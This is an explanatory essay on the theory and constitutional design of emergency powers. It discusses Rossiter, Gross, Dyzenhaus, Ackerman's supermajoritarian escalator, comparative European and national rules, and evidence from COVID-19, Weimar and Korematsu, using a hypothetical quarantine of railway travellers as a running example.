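Rossiter did not expect any government to meet all of these criteria. He called the seventh little more than a "pious hope", especially under a president. Abraham Lincoln, whom he considered the greatest constitutional dictator, broke the second by appointing himself, though Rossiter thought Lincoln had no alternative. Lincoln also made a lasting change when he emancipated slaves. Rossiter accepted lasting measures if they were indispensable, if leaders openly acknowledged them, and if the people or the legislature eventually approved them. He relied mainly on the legislature to enforce the criteria because he thought courts had been powerless to restrain executives in a crisis. Even then, he thought every use of emergency powers leaves the state permanently stronger, but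 he preferred that to conquest or a complete dictatorship.

The minister cannot meet the fourth criterion, and Rossiter is inconsistent about whether a government may then act. He insisted that emergency action have a legal basis, but also wrote that any president or prime minister true to their constitutional duty would act illegally if the life of the state required it. He made a more useful proposal for the United States, in which the president could declare an emergency provisionally and Congress would have to vote immediately on whether to confirm it. Under a similar law, the minister could detain people on Friday and seek the legislature's approval on Monday. William Quirk, who introduced the 2002 edition, objected that a government cannot meet most of the criteria in an open-ended emergency such as the war on terrorism. His objection applies less to a three-week quarantine, which has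 an obvious end.

### Gross's extra-legal measures

The law professor Oren Gross thought it might sometimes be better for officials to break the law than for legislators to stretch it. In "Chaos and Rules" (2003), he described two usual approaches to emergencies. Governments can apply the ordinary rules unchanged, which may leave people defenceless, or they can add exceptions, which tend to stay in the law and spread to ordinary cases.

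Under Gross's "extra-legal measures" model, the minister may detain the travellers if that seems necessary to protect the public from a calamity, but must openly admit having done so. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to approve. If it approves, it might re-elect the minister, or the legislature might pass an act protecting the minister from lawsuits. If it disapproves, prosecutors might bring charges, and the detainees might win compensation. Either way, the original rule stays in place, so the next minister who wants to detain healthy people must take the same risk.

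Gross wanted officials to be unsure how the public would respond. A minister who may go to prison for ordering a detention has a strong reason to ask whether it is needed. Thomas Jefferson had a similar idea of official duty. As Quirk recounts, Jefferson did not believe that the constitution allowed him to buy Louisiana from France in 1803, but he thought that officials must sometimes take such risks and "throw themselves on their country". Quirk adds that Americans could have punished the president, though they could not have given the territory back to Napoleon.

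The public may be a poor judge of harm to people it dislikes. In 1942 the United States interned about 70,000 citizens of Japanese ancestry, in what Quirk says was probably the country's greatest abuse of emergency power. The policy was popular, Congress supported it, and the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for disobeying it. A minister whose 4,000 detainees belonged to an unpopular minority would have little reason to fear punishment. Gross's model also relies on officials to admit that they broke the law, but a government can usually find a lawyer to argue that it did not.

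### Dyzenhaus on legality

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus thinks officials should never act outside the law. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that a statute authorising whatever the government wants is not enough to satisfy the rule of law. Officials must also act fairly and reasonably, give reasons, and answer to someone independent. A "legal black hole" is an area where the law places no limits on them. Dyzenhaus thinks a "grey hole" is worse, because a few token procedures make uncontrolled power look lawful. An example would be a review board that met detainees but could not release them.

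Dyzenhaus wants legislatures to share the work with judges by designing procedures that suit emergencies. He takes an interest in experiments such as Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, where lawyers with security clearance can challenge secret evidence on behalf of people who are not allowed to see it. For the station case, he would want a quarantine law with prompt hearings. If there were no such law, the minister should ask the legislature to pass one. A legislature can act quickly. In May 1940 the British Parliament took a single day to give the government sweeping powers over people and property.

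But even one day might be too long for this virus. If the travellers will have boarded flights by midnight, a government strictly committed to legality has to let them go. Dyzenhaus's strongest reply is that such cases are rare, and that a doctrine allowing officials to break the law would also appeal to ministers who merely find the legislature inconvenient. A legislature can make these cases rarer by planning ahead, though Locke would say it can never prevent them entirely.

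### Are emergencies really exceptional?

Schmitt, Rossiter and Gross all distinguish sharply between normal times and emergencies. The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar questions this distinction in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009). She argues that liberal states pursue order and safety every day and continue to care about rights during a crisis. Because an emergency is more urgent and affects more people, officials may have to weigh these values differently, but the same values still apply and necessity does not excuse everything.

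Ordinary quarantine illustrates Lazar's point. Many countries can already detain a patient with infectious tuberculosis to protect others, even though the patient has done nothing wrong. The station detention applies the same reasoning to more people, with much less evidence about each. If the minister's ordinary duties continue, the detainees should receive an explanation, decent conditions, payment for lost wages and release as soon as a test clears them. Lazar's approach explains well how to treat people in the barracks, but it helps less in deciding whether the minister may detain them when a statute forbids it.

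The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben is much more suspicious of emergency rule. He argues in *State of Exception* (2005) that it has become a normal technique of government since the First World War, even in democracies. Officials suspend the law while still claiming its force, and can leave people with no clear legal status. His leading example is the prisoners held by the United States at Guantánamo Bay, who at first had neither the rights of criminal defendants nor those of prisoners of war. He thinks temporary dictatorships meant to protect democracy, like those Rossiter defended, have often helped to destroy it.

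Agamben would ask what the government will do with the barracks and the list of travellers after the three weeks. That is a good question even if the virus is real. But people cannot tell whether the virus is real from a general suspicion of emergencies. In February 2020 Agamben described Italy's first measures against Covid-19 as a frantic response to a supposed epidemic little different from influenza. Within weeks, hospitals in northern Italy were overwhelmed.

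### When the public cannot judge afterwards

Locke and Gross both rely on people being able to look back and decide whether an official acted well. But if the detention works, there will be no epidemic for them to see. Suppose warnings as strong as the minister's are correct one time in ten, and the virus would otherwise kill 100,000 people. If detention always works, it will save an average of 10,000 lives per warning, which most people would think worth confining 4,000 people for three weeks. Yet nine times out of ten, the public will learn that there was no virus. If it punishes every false alarm, later ministers will hesitate even when the warning is correct, but if it forgives every one, the threat of punishment will no longer restrain them. People would need to judge the minister by the evidence available on Friday evening instead of by what happened afterwards.

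The public may not be allowed to see that evidence. If it shows how the attacker made the virus, publishing it could help someone else make another. The minister could admit the detention and keep the reasons secret, but the public would be approving it on trust. Gross's model lets representatives judge on the public's behalf, so a legislative committee could examine the evidence in private. This would resemble the closed hearings that interest Dyzenhaus, and would need similar protections to stop the government from choosing what the committee sees.

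If a minister obeys the law and a virus then kills nearly everyone, nobody will be left to hold the minister responsible. The prospect of a trial can therefore discourage officials from doing too much about an existential risk, but not from doing too little. Officials can also prevent the public from judging them by cancelling elections or closing courts. Locke's last resort was for the people to resist, which might be hopeless against a government whose soldiers were machines.

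The Roman procedure and Rossiter's second criterion depend less on hindsight, because someone else has to agree before the emergency power begins. Dyzenhaus's independent judge could hear complaints while the travellers were still in the barracks, and free anyone who had never been at the station. These checks can work without the government telling the public everything. But if the minister cannot show the evidence even to a judge, the 4,000 have only the minister's word that they need to be held.

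## How do constitutions grant emergency powers and limit them?

The health minister had to choose between an epidemic and an unlawful detention because no law covered the danger. Many countries try to avoid such a choice by deciding in advance who may declare an emergency, what officials may do during it and how ordinary government returns.

### The constitutional and legislative models

*The Law of the Exception* (2004), by the political scientists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, compares two ways of granting and limiting emergency powers. In the constitutional model, which descends from the Roman dictatorship, the constitution contains a second, temporary set of rules for crises. Declaring an emergency gives the executive extra powers, which end when the emergency does. In the legislative model, the legislature grants extra powers to the executive through ordinary statutes, supervises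 their use, and can amend or repeal the statutes.

The drafters of a constitution have to guess at dangers decades ahead. A legislature can fit a statute to a present danger, but the statute looks like any other law, so it may outlast the danger and courts may come to treat it as normal. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, quotes Ferejohn and Pasquino's observation that unstable democracies use emergency powers far more than stable ones, often to keep the government in office. Unstable countries have more crises, and stable ones often deal with theirs by statute without declaring an emergency, so this pattern doesn't show that emergency clauses make countries unstable.

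The United States relies on the legislative model. Its constitution has no comprehensive set of emergency rules, according to Defense One's *What Trump Could Do If He Declares a State of Emergency* (2018). It does allow the suspension of habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court review the detention, during a rebellion or invasion. Congress added other emergency powers through separate statutes. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman cites a count of at least 470 statutes, passed between the Great Depression and the Cold War, that gave presidents some power during a declared national emergency.

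The National Emergencies Act of 1976 created a common procedure for using these powers. The president can declare an emergency without Congress's approval, but must publish the declaration, name the statutes the government will rely on, and report its orders and spending to Congress. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice. Each house of Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider ending it. The Act does not define an emergency, because the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to add a definition.

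Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote of both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional, so Congress amended the Act to require a resolution that the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If all 100 senators vote, a president with the support of 34 can keep an emergency going against the other 66 and the entire House. The one-year limit therefore does not stop a president with that support from continuing an emergency. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, noted that the country had been under at least one state of emergency for forty years.

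### What counts as an emergency?

Most European countries put at least some of their rules for emergencies in their constitutions. *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* (Horváth, 2025) compares 40 of these constitutions. Only those of Monaco and Bosnia and Herzegovina do not mention emergencies. Another 11 mention them briefly, 21 set out at least one type of emergency with some basic rules, and six have long and detailed provisions. A country whose constitution says little about emergencies may have detailed rules elsewhere. The Czech constitution barely mentions war, for example, but a separate constitutional act covers emergencies in detail.

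Most of these constitutions classify emergencies by cause. Thirty provide for war, 25 for internal threats to the constitutional order and 18 for disasters. This could cause trouble after the release of an engineered virus, because officials might not know for weeks whether a foreign state, a domestic group or a careless laboratory was responsible. Portugal avoids the problem by classifying emergencies by severity. Its government can use either a "state of emergency" or a stricter "state of siege" against foreign aggression, a threat to democracy or a public disaster, but the choice has to be proportionate.

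Section 37 of South Africa's constitution allows a state of emergency only when war, invasion, general insurrection, disorder, natural disaster or another public emergency threatens the life of the nation, and the declaration is necessary to restore peace and order. Canada's Emergencies Act instead divides emergencies into four categories with different time limits. Parliament must renew a declaration after 30 days for a threat to public order, 60 for an international emergency, 90 for a natural disaster and 120 for a war.

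Ackerman prefers separate categories because powers suited to a war of survival are too broad for a terrorist attack. But the more precisely a constitution describes each emergency, the more likely it is that a new danger will fit none of the descriptions. A phrase like "other public emergency" covers new dangers, but it gives much more discretion to whoever declares the emergency, so the other limits have to be stronger.

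### Who starts an emergency, and what happens if nobody acts?

Rossiter thought that the people who will hold emergency power should not decide when it begins or ends. Few constitutions follow that advice completely.

| Rules | Who can start it | Who must approve an extension | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, state of defence | Two-thirds of the Bundestag, with the consent of the Bundesrat | Nobody | It continues |
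| Poland, state of emergency | The president, at the government's request | The lower house, once, for up to 60 days | It ends after 90 days at most |
| South Africa, section 37 | The president, under an Act of Parliament | A majority of the National Assembly, then 60 per cent each time | It ends after 21 days, or when the extension runs out |
| United States, National Emergencies Act | The president | The president, every year | It continues for as long as the president renews it |

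Germany added most of its emergency rules in 1968. Its state of defence applies when an armed attack has begun or is imminent. If the Bundestag (the elected parliament) and the Bundesrat (which represents the state governments) cannot meet, a joint committee of their members can act for them, but it may not amend the constitution. If an attack has begun and no federal body can declare a state of defence at once, the state of defence legally starts when the attack began. A country can therefore require a two-thirds vote to declare an emergency without being left defenceless for the first few hours.

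The German rules are weaker on ending an emergency. The Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent, can end a state of defence at any time and must do so once the danger has passed, but the state of defence has no expiry date. Its opponents must therefore assemble a majority to end it, whereas in South Africa supporters of an emergency must assemble one to extend it. This difference matters a great deal when many legislators would rather not vote at all, for fear of being blamed if an attack follows.

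France gives its president even more freedom. Under Article 16 of its constitution, the president can take emergency powers alone after consulting several officials and the Constitutional Council. The Council publishes its opinion, but the president may ignore it. Since a 2008 amendment, the Council must also give a public opinion after 60 days on whether the conditions for using them still exist.

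Poland's rule is too rigid because it limits a state of emergency to 150 days, even if the danger lasts longer. Ackerman argues that a gap like this between the law and the real danger encourages officials to break the law.

### Which powers does a declaration open?

Article 16 of the French constitution lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require. German law is much more specific about detention. Police must normally bring a detainee before a judge by the end of the day after the arrest. During a state of defence, a federal law may extend this deadline to four days, but only where no judge could act sooner.

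Ackerman suggests sorting emergency powers by purpose. Powers of relief, such as quarantine and the seizure of property, deal with a disaster that has already happened. Powers of prevention, such as detention on suspicion, are meant to stop another attack. He thinks relief needs fewer political safeguards because officials usually see the people affected as unlucky rather than as enemies. Officials would see the 4,000 travellers as unlucky too, but could quickly come to see them more like enemies if investigators suspected that the attacker was among them.

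South Africa's constitution gives unusually detailed protection to anyone detained without trial under a declared emergency. The state must contact a relative or friend, and within five days it must publish the person's name and place of detention. A court must review the detention within ten days and release the person unless continued detention is necessary to restore peace and order. Parliament may not grant officials immunity for unlawful acts, so it cannot pass the protective statute that Gross's model allows.

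### Which rights stay out of reach?

Horváth found that 25 of the 40 European constitutions have rules on restricting rights in an emergency. Five give a general permission to restrict rights. Ireland's is the broadest, because its constitution cannot be used to invalidate a law that parliament passes expressly to secure public safety in a war or armed rebellion, unless the law imposes the death penalty. Eight constitutions list the rights a government may restrict, ten list those it may not, and Albania's and Poland's have both lists.

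Listing the rights that a government may restrict is safer in principle than listing those it may not, because any right the drafters forgot stays protected. The protection still depends on which rights are listed. The privacy of communications is among those most often listed, so a government could use a declared emergency to justify reading everyone's messages. Among the constitutions that instead list protected rights, Liechtenstein's goes little further than European treaty law requires, while those of Estonia, Serbia and Ukraine protect more than twenty rights.

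Treaties add minimum requirements to these national rules. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend duties under the treaty (called derogation) only in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation and that the state has officially proclaimed. Each measure must be strictly necessary and consistent with the state's other international obligations. The state must promptly tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which duties it has suspended and why, and tell them again when the suspension ends.

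Even in an emergency, states may not suspend the Covenant's rights to life, to recognition as a person before the law, or to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The bans on torture, slavery, retroactive criminal punishment and imprisonment for failing to fulfil a contract also remain in force. Emergency measures may not discriminate solely on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. Nationality is not on that list, although foreigners bore most of the burden in the American detentions that troubled Waldron.

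Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights also requires a war or other public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and it uses the same test of strict necessity. Its list of rights that can never be suspended is shorter. It covers life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war, and the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment, but not freedom of religion. A country that is party to both treaties must meet the stricter rule on each point. Neither treaty limits how long an emergency can last or specifies who must approve it. Claudia Cinnirella (2025) points out in *'Emergency Powers' of the European Union* that human rights treaties leave those matters to national constitutions.

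The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts drew up in Sicily in 1984, define the vague phrase "threatens the life of the nation" more precisely. The danger must affect the whole population and at least part of the country. It must also threaten people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone are not enough. A government may not derogate merely because it fears a possible future danger, and its own judgement that a measure is necessary is not conclusive. The principles are not binding, but lawyers often use them to interpret the Covenant.

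An engineered virus spreading from a railway station would very probably meet this definition. A programme to look for anyone who might design such a virus probably would not, so the government would have to defend it as an ordinary limitation on privacy. A credible warning of an attack that has not yet happened falls between these cases. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009, in a case about terrorism suspects in Britain, that a state need not wait for a disaster before derogating.

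### Parliament, elections and the constitution itself

A government with emergency powers could try to make them permanent by dissolving parliament or rewriting the constitution. Poland forbids changes to its constitution, its election laws and its emergency laws during an emergency. France forbids the president to dissolve the National Assembly while using emergency powers under Article 16 of its constitution.

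Whether to hold elections during an emergency is a more difficult question. Voters who have just lived through an attack may be easy to frighten, and an epidemic may make campaigning impossible, but a government that can postpone elections may be tempted to prolong the emergency. Poland holds no national elections during an emergency or for 90 days afterwards. A state of emergency there can last 150 days, so it can delay elections by about eight months at most. Germany extends a parliamentary term that would expire during a state of defence until six months after the state of defence ends, with no limit on the length of the extension. Parliament, rather than the government, decides when the state of defence ends, which protects German voters.

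### What can courts review?

In South Africa, any competent court can rule on whether a declaration of emergency, its extension or any measure taken under it is valid. Germany forbids any interference with its constitutional court's work during a state of defence.

Ackerman would give courts a smaller role at the start of an emergency. He thinks a country that has just been attacked cannot wait for a full trial of whether the emergency is real, so judges should step in early only in the most egregious cases. Their main task would come later, when an emergency has expired and a popular president refuses to give up the powers. A court deciding whether a danger is serious enough must weigh secret evidence against the word of the security services. It can much more easily check whether an extension that needed 80 votes in the Senate received only 75. Constitution-makers who doubt their judges'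 courage therefore have a good reason to write limits as dates and numbers.

Bjørnskov and Voigt have tried to compare all these choices at once. According to Horváth, they coded 31 features of 351 constitutions, some no longer in force, and found that the emergency provisions fall into six broad clusters. They also built an index of emergency powers, which scores a constitution higher the more easily the government can obtain such powers and the more it gains from them. Researchers can use the index to test whether high-scoring constitutions have different results from low-scoring ones. But a single score can hide important differences. Suppose one constitution lets a president declare an emergency alone for 21 days, while another requires a two-thirds vote but sets no end date. They might get similar scores, even though frequent short abuses are more likely under the first and a rare but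 lasting abuse is more likely under the second.

### The European Union's emergency powers

The EU was built mainly on economic treaties, and at first it dealt with emergencies by letting member states temporarily depart from the rules. It has gradually acquired emergency powers of its own. Cinnirella argues that scattered treaty articles on economic crises, sudden migration, disasters, terrorism and armed attack now amount to a system.

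The EU's most widely used emergency power is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It lets the Council, made up of national ministers, adopt emergency economic measures proposed by the European Commission. The Council used it to secure medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic and to respond to the risk that Russia would cut off gas. The Council decides by a qualified majority, so one government cannot block a measure, and the European Parliament has no vote. Judges can annul a measure for a manifest error, but they leave the Council wide discretion. They are likely to be stricter about rights, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has no derogation clause that would let the EU suspend rights in an emergency. The EU can only limit rights in proportion to a legitimate aim.

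A proposal from the European Parliament would replace Article 122 with a general emergency clause. Parliament and the Council could together give the Commission "extraordinary powers" and would set their scope and duration in the same decision. Either Parliament or the Council could revoke the powers at any time by a simple majority, which is a much stronger check than the American Act provides. Cinnirella objects that the proposal does not define an emergency or require that member states be unable to cope alone. She also fears that legislators would have to settle the limits of the new powers during a crisis, when they have little time to think.

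### Ackerman's escalator

Ackerman proposes a "supermajoritarian escalator" that would make emergencies steadily harder to prolong. His plan, written with terrorism in mind, lets the executive declare an emergency only after an attack that has killed large numbers of people and threatens to lead to more. The declaration lapses within a week, or two if the legislature is not in session, unless a majority of legislators approves it. Each approval lasts about two months. The first renewal needs 60 per cent of the vote, the second 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent.

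In a legislature with 400 seats, and with invented figures for support, it would work like this:

| Vote | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 201 | 350 | The emergency continues |
| Second | 240 | 310 | The emergency continues |
| Third | 280 | 285 | The emergency continues |
| Fourth | 320 | 270 | The emergency lapses |

The power ends about six months after the attack, although 67.5 per cent of the members still favour it, enough to declare a state of defence in the German Bundestag. Stopping the emergency takes 200 members at the first vote but only 81 at the fourth. The government could not declare a new one the next day, because that would require a new attack and the threshold would fall only gradually, to 70 per cent after two months and 60 per cent after four.

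Ackerman gives several reasons for letting a minority end an emergency that most members support. Six months in detention disrupts a life far more than a week does, so longer detention should require a stronger case. A governing party can win votes by presenting itself as the nation's saviour, which is harder if the emergency depends on the opposition's consent. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has reason to use the powers mildly. Legislators who care about civil liberties can also oppose the emergency on the third vote without seeming weak on terrorism, because they have already voted for it twice.

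South Africa's 60 per cent rule was the first real escalator that Ackerman found, but it raises the required majority only once. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely without votes from other parties. An 80 per cent threshold would have required 54 more votes.

The escalator also gives the government a reason to hide its mistakes from the legislators whose votes it needs. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. The committees would decide how much to publish, and would have to report to the legislature before each vote, in secret if necessary. Security agencies would compensate innocent detainees from their own budgets, which would make it expensive to hold people without checking who they are.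 Emergency detention would last no more than 45 to 60 days, and the bans on torture and censorship would stay in force throughout.

### Objections to the escalator

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), the constitutional lawyers Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge rejected Ackerman's plan, which aims mainly to reassure a frightened public so that it does not demand permanent restrictions. They reply that a government should first make people safer, and that false reassurance can remove useful pressure to do so. Much of the most effective work, such as translating and comparing intelligence, is dull and never stops. In their view, a country may need narrow powers all the time, which the plan's brief grants of broad power would not provide. DNA screening, for example, would be of little use if it lapsed after six months.

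They also expect that politicians would use the emergency label if it were available. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping centre, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that it was not an emergency. If a major attack happened every five years and each led to a six-month emergency, the country would spend a tenth of its time under exceptional rules.

Tribe and Gudridge doubt that repeated votes would make legislators more moderate. Research on group decisions suggests that like-minded people often become more extreme as they deliberate, and that some hide their doubts when everyone else seems to agree. Tribe and Gudridge admit that nobody can know in advance whether this would happen. Their objection that Ackerman leaves most of the emergency powers undefined is harder to answer. If Congress lists the powers beforehand, they may not fit the crisis, but if it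 waits, it must choose them in the panicked days after an attack. Tribe and Gudridge would rather keep ordinary constitutional law in force and let courts adapt it, as American judges did over two decades of Cold War security cases.

Ackerman thinks courts correct their mistakes too slowly to cope with repeated attacks. Congress did not compensate the surviving Japanese American internees until 1988. If attacks come every few years, he argues, judges will keep adding permissive precedents and never come to regret them. Ackerman (2004) adds in *This Is Not a War* that courts do little to restrain a president who describes terrorism as a war. Once the public accepts that description, a president can present the invasion of another country as one more battle that needs no new consent from Congress. A declared emergency would let presidents act firmly without claiming to be at war.

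The escalator works well for mass detention after an attack, where the harm to innocent people grows and the benefit usually shrinks. It is much riskier if the danger is still growing after six months. A party with 81 of 400 seats in the legislature could then end a necessary quarantine, or demand something unrelated in return for its votes. Ackerman criticises Poland's fixed limit because it can separate the law from the real danger. That criticism also applies to his own plan, though less strongly, because 80 per cent of legislators might well agree to extend the powers if the danger were obvious. The plan also requires an actual attack, which is unsuitable for a weapon that could kill millions on its first use. Ackerman accepts that threats to a nation's survival need different rules.

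The escalator's security also depends on where a country writes it down. Ackerman thought an amendment to the American constitution was hopeless, so he proposed a statute, but a later Congress could repeal it through ordinary legislation. Even a constitutional rule may not be secure. South Africa can amend section 37 with two-thirds of the National Assembly, or 267 votes, and the support of six of the nine provinces. If it adopted Ackerman's 80 per cent threshold for the fourth vote, 270 members would be too few to extend an emergency but, with those provinces, could abolish the threshold. A ban on constitutional amendments during an emergency, like Poland's, would prevent this.

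## Have the limits on emergency powers held in practice?

No country has adopted Ackerman's full escalator, so nobody knows how well it would work. Other limits have a long record, because emergencies are common. At least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014 (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2021, *This time is different*). Researchers have used this record to study what leads governments to declare emergencies and whether democracies suffer as a result. Individual cases are better evidence of which limits worked and why.

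### Emergencies and democratic decline

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. The study covered sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. It combined lists of declared emergencies with ratings from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute in Sweden, which asks more than 3,000 experts to assess how democratic countries are.

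That figure is a relative risk. If 4 in 100 democracies would decline over some period without an emergency, about 7 in 100 would decline with one. The estimate also depends on the details of the analysis. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), covered the same years and number of countries but put the increase at 59 per cent.

Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) describes one way an emergency could damage democracy. Few rulers now want to be seen abolishing democracy, and an emergency lets them gain power while appearing to follow the constitution. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey declared an emergency that allowed him to issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs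 and closed 1,500 civil groups.

### Why the correlation does not settle cause

Wars, revolts and terrorist attacks can lead a government to declare an emergency and can also weaken democracy directly. Comparing years with and without emergencies can therefore make declarations look harmful even when they have no effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that democracies have a 6 per cent chance of declining in a year of crisis and a 2 per cent chance in a calm year, whether or not the government declares an emergency. Out of 1,000 years of democratic government in various countries, 100 are years of crisis. Governments declare emergencies in 70 of those and in 90 of the 900 calm years. On average, democracy would decline in 6 of the 160 emergency years (3.8 per cent) and 18 of the 840 other years (2.1 per cent).

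| | Crisis years | Calm years | Expected declines | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 70 | 90 | 6 | 3.75% |
| No emergency | 30 | 810 | 18 | 2.14% |

Democracies in this example are 75 per cent more likely to decline under an emergency, even though the emergencies do no harm. Lührmann and Rooney adjusted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality, but researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured. The severity of a crisis is hard to measure, and a leader's intentions are harder still. A president who already plans to dismantle democracy may declare an emergency as one step in the plan, and might have found another way without one. Lührmann and Rooney's comparison with a fever allows for this, since a fever is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse.

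Studies of declared emergencies also miss governments that never declare one. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, a long series of presidential orders in India amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A crisis can also harm democracy in ways other than through emergency powers. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism does more damage by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding democratic politics.

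The correlation still gives courts, journalists and opposition parties good reason to watch a government more closely once it declares an emergency, whether the declaration causes the danger or is only a sign of it.

### What governments did during COVID-19

The pandemic made it easier to compare countries, because almost every government faced the same virus at about the same time. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt followed each country day by day until it declared one, and used their index of emergency powers to try to explain the declarations. They scored how easily a government can declare an emergency separately from the powers it gains by doing so, such as dissolving parliament or censoring the media.

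Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments, in democracies and autocracies alike, were much more likely to declare an emergency when they stood to gain more power from doing so. Governments were also significantly more likely to declare one as recorded infections rose. How easy the constitution made it to declare an emergency had no clear effect, and neither did the number of hospital beds. Bjørnskov and Voigt concluded that governments had behaved like "power-maximizers" and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, but their result on infections does not support the second conclusion.

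Many governments avoided declaring an emergency because they could rule by decree without one. Among democracies whose constitutions gave the executive little decree power, 79 per cent declared an emergency. Among those with extensive decree powers, 41 per cent did so if a declaration would have added few powers, and 60 per cent if it would have added many. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees, and India's government locked down the whole country without involving parliament. Strict rules for declared emergencies may therefore achieve little if a constitution also lets the executive rule by decree without declaring one.

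Bjørnskov and Voigt also looked for attacks on press freedom and found 132, including arrests of journalists and new laws against "fake news". They presented this as evidence that many governments had used the pandemic as a pretext. But governments that had declared an emergency were not significantly more likely to do this than others. The clearest difference was among autocracies, where 52 per cent of those whose constitutions offered large emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16 per cent of those offering few.

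The law professors Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Bound Executive* (2020), based on a survey of more than 100 countries. They recorded the legal basis of each government's response to COVID-19 and found that oversight by courts and legislatures, and resistance from regional or local governments, had constrained national leaders. Courts checked whether governments had declared emergencies properly, weighed restrictions against rights, and sometimes ordered governments to do more against the virus. A summary by the same authors, *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, adds that courts also supervised decisions to postpone elections.

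These findings are partly a matter of interpretation. Bjørnskov and Voigt replied that dozens of lawsuits against a government may show that judges are vigilant, but may also show that the government keeps overstepping its powers. *Expectations and Vietnam’s responses during COVID-19* objects that local authorities have executive power too, and can threaten citizens as well as protect them. A mayor who defies the national government to impose a harsher lockdown checks that government's power but does little to help residents.

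Ginsburg and Versteeg think pandemics differ from wars and terrorist attacks because they develop slowly, the relevant information is scattered around the country, and the national government needs local authorities to carry out its policy. An engineered virus might fit this description after the first few weeks, but not on the night when a minister has to decide whether to detain everyone who passed through a railway station.

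Some governments bypassed their legislatures. Serbia's constitution requires parliament to confirm a state of emergency, but the government argued that parliament could not meet because of a ban on gatherings of more than 100 people, which it had imposed four days before declaring the emergency. In February 2021 the lower house of the Czech parliament refused to extend an emergency, and within days the government declared another at the request of regional governors. *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy* attributes an unconstitutional Czech declaration to "executive arrogance".

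Early in the pandemic, V-Dem assessed the risk to democracy in each country using nine standards for emergency measures, including that governments should not expand executive power without a sunset clause and oversight. It placed 48 countries at high risk. This forecast took account of whether democracy was already in decline, so it cannot show what the pandemic itself caused. The institute's *Democracy Report 2021* found that nine democracies had committed major violations of the standards in 2020 and 23 had committed moderate ones, while most had committed neither.

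Other governments failed by doing too little. *Executive Overreach and Underreach in the Pandemic* notes that while a few leaders pursued autocratic aims, some did almost nothing about the virus. Limits on power can't correct inaction, but a court sometimes can by ordering the government to act.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, all fifty US governors used sweeping emergency powers, and many legislatures later reduced them. At least 47 states considered new limits and more than two dozen approved some, according to a tally reported by Reason, a libertarian magazine. *Emergency Powers and State Legislative Capacity During the COVID-19 Pandemic* recounts that the highest courts of Michigan and Wisconsin had already struck down emergency orders. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls the legislative response a shortsighted overcorrection. This criticism is stronger for some limits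 than for others. If an emergency expired after a month, a governor facing a worse epidemic could probably persuade legislators to renew it. But Kentucky barred emergency orders that interfere with prayer or protest, which could be disastrous if a much deadlier virus spread in crowds.

### Weimar's Article 48

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take whatever measures were necessary to restore public order, including using the army and suspending seven basic rights. Parliament, the Reichstag, could cancel any measure by a simple majority. President Friedrich Ebert used the article often, including against uprisings in 1923, and the republic survived.

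The Reichstag's power to cancel emergency decrees failed as a safeguard in July 1930. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning could not get his budget through the Reichstag, so President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by decree. The Reichstag cancelled the decrees two days later. Hindenburg then used a separate power to dissolve the Reichstag, and issued new decrees before voters could elect another. In the September election, the Nazi Party went from 12 seats to 107. After that, the Social Democrats stopped voting to cancel Brüning's decrees because they feared that a worse government would replace his. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while the president issued about sixty emergency decrees.

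On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire at the Reichstag building, President Hindenburg used Article 48 of the Weimar constitution to suspend freedom of speech, freedom of assembly and personal liberty. The suspension had no end date and lasted until the defeat of Nazi Germany in 1945. Article 48 had already let chancellors govern for almost three years without a parliamentary majority, and it gave Hitler a ready means of suspending rights when he took office. It did not create the Nazi movement or the economic depression that helped the movement grow.

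### Korematsu and the steel mills

Fred Korematsu, an American citizen, refused to leave his home in California when the army excluded people of Japanese ancestry from the west coast in 1942. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three in December 1944, accepting the army's judgement that the exclusion was a military necessity. By then the policy had been in force for more than two and a half years, and the army had announced its end the day before the ruling.

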